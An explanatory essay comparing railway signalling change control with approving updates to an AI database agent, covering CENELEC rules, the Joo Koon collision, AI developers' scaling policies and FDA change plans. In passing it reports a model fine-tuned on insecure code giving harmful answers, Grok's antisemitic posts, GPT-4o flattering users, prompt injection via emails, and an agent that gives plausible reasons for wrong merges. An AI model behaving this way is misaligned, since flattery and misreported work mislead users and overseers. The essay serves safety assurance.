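A signalling system stays in service for decades after its trials, and the railway will want to change it many times. Each approval covers only the version and configuration that people tested. If a railway moves a signal by 50 m, the interlocking's program stays the same but its data no longer match the track, so the old test results no longer show that the junction is safe.

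CENELEC's *Railway applications* requires the supplier to record the exact software version before delivery and to build in an identifier that staff check after loading the software. The supplier must be able to reproduce that version later and know where it is installed, so that a fault found at one junction is corrected at every junction using that version. Whoever installs a new release also needs a way to restore the previous one.

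The database agent's configuration consists of the model version, the system prompt (its standing instructions), the tools, the permissions and the automatic checks. Developers often offer both a fixed version of a model and a name that always points to the newest version. If a company uses that name, its agent may start running on a model nobody there has tested.

### From change request to new release

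Suppose a supplier wants an interlocking to release a route 60 seconds after a signaller cancels it, instead of 120. Before starting work, the supplier must decide whether the change is major or minor. A major change must comply with the whole of EN 50716, even if the software was developed before the standard existed, while a minor one only has to follow the maintenance procedure. The supplier justifies the decision in writing to the validator, and at SIL 1 and above the assessor also evaluates it and records the result.

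The supplier then analyses what the change could affect, including hardware, other software, and the system's users and surroundings. For example, a shorter delay might release the points while an approaching train is still braking. The supplier must state in the analysis which checks to repeat, and must consider multiple changes together because several small ones may require a complete retest.

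Someone must authorise a change before anyone makes it. The team then returns to the phase that the change affects and repeats every phase after it. A new delay changes the requirements, so the team returns to an early phase, while correcting a misspelt label on a screen might only mean returning to the coding. The team may retest just the changed components, everything they affect, or the complete system. In each case, the people who revalidate the software must be as independent as those who first validated it. This prevents a supplier from passing a strict first approval and then approving its own updates.

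### Six criteria for a significant change

The European Commission's common safety method applies the same idea to the railway as a whole, including changes to working procedures and organisation. If a change affects safety, the proposer judges whether it is significant by six criteria:

- consequence: the credible worst case if the changed system fails, allowing for safeguards outside it;
- novelty, both for the industry and for the organisation making the change;
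- complexity;
- monitoring: whether the railway can observe the change throughout its life and step in;
- reversibility: whether the railway can return to the old system;
- accumulation: recent safety-related changes that the proposer judged not significant at the time.

A significant change requires the full procedure. For any other, the proposer only has to keep documents that justify the decision.

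The regulation gives no weights or thresholds for deciding whether a change is significant. Unless a national rule applies, the proposer decides by expert judgement. This is a weak point, because the proposer saves a lot of money by finding a change insignificant, and no assessment body has to review that finding. EN 50716 is stricter here, since the assessor at least sees how the supplier classified the change.

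### Two signalling systems at Joo Koon

In November 2017 Singapore's East-West metro line was partway through changing its signalling system. An extension that had opened in June used a new communications-based train control (CBTC) system from Thales, while the rest of the line kept the old one. Trains switched between the two as they ran.

On 15 November a train set out with a "bubble", a zone in the software that keeps other trains at a safe distance. According to The Straits Times (2017), the train lost this bubble as it passed a trackside device at Clementi. Under the old signalling, it still ran safely to the eastern end of the line and back. After it switched to the new system at Pioneer, a problem appeared, and the driver continued in manual mode to Joo Koon. A second train, with 517 passengers, stopped 36 m behind the first, then moved forward and hit it.

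Malay Mail (2017) reported a preliminary finding that explains why the second train moved. Without the bubble, the new system registered the six-car train ahead as a three-car train. Each car is about 23 m long, so the system would have treated almost 70 m of occupied track as free.

The official investigation traced the collision to the logic of the new software, which could not handle a particular combination of failures. Singapore's transport minister told parliament that 37 people were injured and that the combination arose from running two signalling systems on one line (Khaw, 2018, *Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Two days later, he added that the failures had to occur in a specific order, which Thales had not anticipated (Khaw, 2018, *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question*). Neither the control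 centre nor the drivers knew that a train could lose its bubble. If they had known, the second driver could have switched to manual driving. The regulator, LTA, did not blame the operator, SMRT (LTA, *Financial penalties imposed on SMRT for two rail incidents*).

Thales corrected the software and set up a simulation laboratory in Singapore. The authorities also ran the extension separately until the whole line had the new signalling. Khaw later told parliament that a similar incident could not recur after that change.

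By the six criteria, the mixed line was novel and complex, and the staff could not monitor a failure they did not know was possible. A company that gradually replaces its database agent also runs old and new versions together. The old version might clear the email field of a record it has merged, for example, while the new version treats records without an email address as abandoned and deletes them. Each version could pass every test on its own. CENELEC requires suppliers to prevent harm from different versions running side by side, and the company can do this most simply by switching off the old version before starting the new one.

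### Four changes to the database agent

The criteria can sort the changes that the company is most likely to make. In this comparison, the new prompt tells the agent to ignore accents when it compares names, the new tool sends emails to customers, and the further training uses records of past merges:

| Criterion | New model version | New system prompt | New tool | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
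| Consequence | Same, if permissions and backups stay the same | Same | Worse: nobody can recall an email | Same, if permissions and backups stay the same |
| Novelty | High | Low | High | High |
| Complexity | High: nobody can read the difference | Short text, but its effect is hard to predict | Moderate | High: nobody can read the difference |
| Monitoring | Good for commands to the database | Good for commands to the database | Poor: a program cannot reliably judge the text of an email | Good for commands to the database |
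| Reversibility | Good while the developer keeps the old version | Good | Good, but emails already sent remain | Good if someone keeps the old weights |
| Reopens the approval? | Yes, from testing onwards | Only if it widens the task | Yes, from the hazard analysis onwards | Yes, from testing onwards |

The new tool is the most serious change because it adds hazards. Even a read-only tool can add them, since opening incoming emails exposes the agent to prompt injection.

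When a company replaces an agent's model, the list of hazards still applies, but the old test results become almost worthless. CENELEC lets a supplier reuse evidence for a new version of a development tool if the supplier can credibly identify what has changed and show that serious new faults are unlikely. A developer can describe how it trained a new model, but cannot list every way the model's behaviour differs from the old one's. The company also has to retest its automatic checks, because they may miss mistakes that the old model never made.

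The evidence does not support treating further training as a minor change, even if it sounds less drastic than replacing the model. In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the retrained model gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. Training on past merges is unlikely to have so large an effect, but inspecting the examples cannot rule out a smaller one.

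Changes to the prompt are the hardest case. Anyone can read the new sentence and remove it within seconds, which argues for a light procedure, but a short instruction can have large effects. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok published antisemitic posts for about 16 hours after an update outside the model that included an instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people. A company should therefore run its full set of tests after every prompt change, though it need not repeat the hazard analysis. An instruction to also delete inactive customers would add a new task and reopen the approval.

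Small changes also add up. If 20 edits to the prompt each raise the error rate by 5%, tests will probably miss each one, but together they multiply the error rate by about 2.7. The company should compare each new version with the one it originally approved as well as with the previous one.

### How AI developers decide when to test again

Frontier developers also distinguish large changes from small ones, mainly by capability. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months instead of with each new model. Between reports, it publishes a separate risk analysis if it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment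 or automated research.

The October 2024 version of the policy was more specific. It required a new assessment when a model's effective computing power had grown fourfold, or when six months of further training and other improvements had accumulated. The second condition worked like the railway's criterion of accumulation. Such thresholds are crude, but an outsider can check them, whereas only Anthropic can say what it considers significant. The policy itself also changes quickly, with five versions between February and July 2026.

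OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers more kinds of change. It applies to significant changes in how the company deploys an existing model, such as major new features, if they mean the earlier reports no longer apply. It also applies to small updates that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

Neither approach would necessarily detect a model that has become careless without becoming more capable. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users and agree with almost anything. The company's tests had looked good and users in a trial had liked the update, but some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, began withdrawing it three days later, and then promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a release. It could reverse the change quickly because it still had the previous version.

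Models changed often in 2026. Companies were using Claude Opus 4.6 in April and Claude Opus 5 before the end of the year, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A company that always switched to the newest model would have had to reapprove its agent every few months.

### Would the railway's pace halt AI development?

*Towards a safe MLOps Process for the Continuous Development and Safety Assurance* (Zeller, Waschulzik and colleagues, 2023) says that railways update safety-critical software only every several months or years because reassessment takes so long. If reassessing an AI model took six months and the developer released a new one every three, each model would be two releases out of date when it was approved. The delay could also make people less safe, since a newer model may resist prompt injection better than the old one.

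The objection is strong against a rule that an authority must reassess every version before anyone may use it, but much weaker against a rule that covers only particular uses. Under the narrower rule, the developer could keep training and releasing models while the company used its approved version on the live database and tried the newest one on copies. This works only if the developer keeps the old version available. When a developer retires it, the company loses its approved configuration and can no longer roll back to it, so a promise to support each version for a fixed period would help a lot.

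Retesting an agent can also be much cheaper than retesting an interlocking. With limits that stop 99% of destructive commands, the agent must complete about 2,200 tasks without error. If one copy costs a dollar per hour and completes 200 tasks a day, repeating that test costs about $264. The human work takes longer, because people have to write new traps, check the limits and read the results, but it might take days rather than months.

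### Changes approved in advance

Regulators can reduce the number of later approvals by authorising some changes in advance, as the United States does for medical devices. A manufacturer normally needs a new submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety. A 2022 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, lets the manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises the plan, the manufacturer may make the changes in it without a new submission.

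FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled* (2024) explains the plan's three parts, which the agency kept when it reissued the guidance in August 2025. The manufacturer describes each planned change, says how it will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The changes should be few and specific, and must keep the device within its intended use. Retraining a model on new data of the same kind may qualify.

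The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance, keeps the test data away from the people who train the model, and compares the new version with both the original and the most recent previous one. If a change fails and the manufacturer cannot resolve the cause, it must record the failure and leave the change out. A significant change that departs from the plan will probably need a new submission.

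Most makers of AI-enabled devices do not use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to research reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). One possible reason is that a manufacturer has to know in some detail what it will want to change.

A developer of general-purpose models would find that very hard, since a new version may behave differently in thousands of uses. The company with the database agent could manage it because it has to describe only one use. Its plan might allow a new version of the same developer's model if the task, tools and permissions stay the same and the agent passes 2,200 ordinary tasks and 300 traps. Otherwise the old version would stay in place.

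Such a plan must also limit the number of attempts. An agent that falls into 1% of traps has about a 5% chance of avoiding 300 in a row by luck. If the engineer tries 20 equally poor versions, each on 300 fresh traps, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass. Reusing the same traps is worse, because the engineer can adjust the prompt until the agent passes those traps, though it may be no better at avoiding others. The administrator should therefore keep the traps secret, replace them regularly and count every attempt. The change could go back to a full review after, for example, two failures.

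### Evidence from an automated process

The safe.trAIn team wanted to update its obstacle detector often, because new conditions on the line, faults found in service or new legal requirements could each make retraining necessary. Zeller and colleagues designed a process in which each stage of development produces evidence for the safety case. Engineers test the trained model alone, then with the rest of the software in a simulation, then on the real hardware. The detector runs in shadow mode on the track before it controls anything. An independent assessor examines the evidence before release, and monitoring in service supplies data for the next version.

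The safety case is a computer model that links each claim to its evidence. When a component changes, a program could in principle mark which claims depend on outdated tests, and the assessor could concentrate on those.

The design does not show how much time the process would save. Some stages, such as choosing the architecture, need people. Others were still open problems, such as describing the operating conditions precisely enough for a program to derive test scenarios from them. Automation also cannot produce evidence that nobody knows how to produce, and safe.trAIn ended with four of its safety concerns unresolved.

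The database agent is easier to retest. Each night a program could copy the database, run the agent on the test tasks, try a forbidden deletion, restore a backup and put the results in a dated report. Most of the safety case for a new model would then be ready by the next morning. The administrator would still have to judge whether the tests were the right ones, and a long report of passed tests may make that easy to forget.

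### Withdrawing an approval

An approval that allows quick changes must also be quick to withdraw. CENELEC requires a supplier investigating a reported problem to take proportionate measures to reduce the risk in the meantime, such as a speed limit. Singapore did something equivalent by immediately separating the two signalling systems and correcting the cause later.

The company could revoke the agent's write access automatically when the limits start blocking more destructive commands, which would reveal a worse model sooner than waiting for an actual loss. Suppose the limits stop 99% of destructive commands and one gets through in every 73,000 tasks. If a new model issues destructive commands ten times as often, one gets through in every 7,300 tasks. At 200 tasks a day, the company would wait about five weeks on average for the first loss. But the limits would block nearly three commands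 a day, up from about one every four days, so the company could detect the change within a few days, probably before it lost any data.

This works only for mistakes that breach the limits. A model that merges the wrong customer records and gives plausible reasons would trigger no alarm, so the administrator still has to check a sample of merges by hand. The program that revokes access should also cancel any unfinished transaction.
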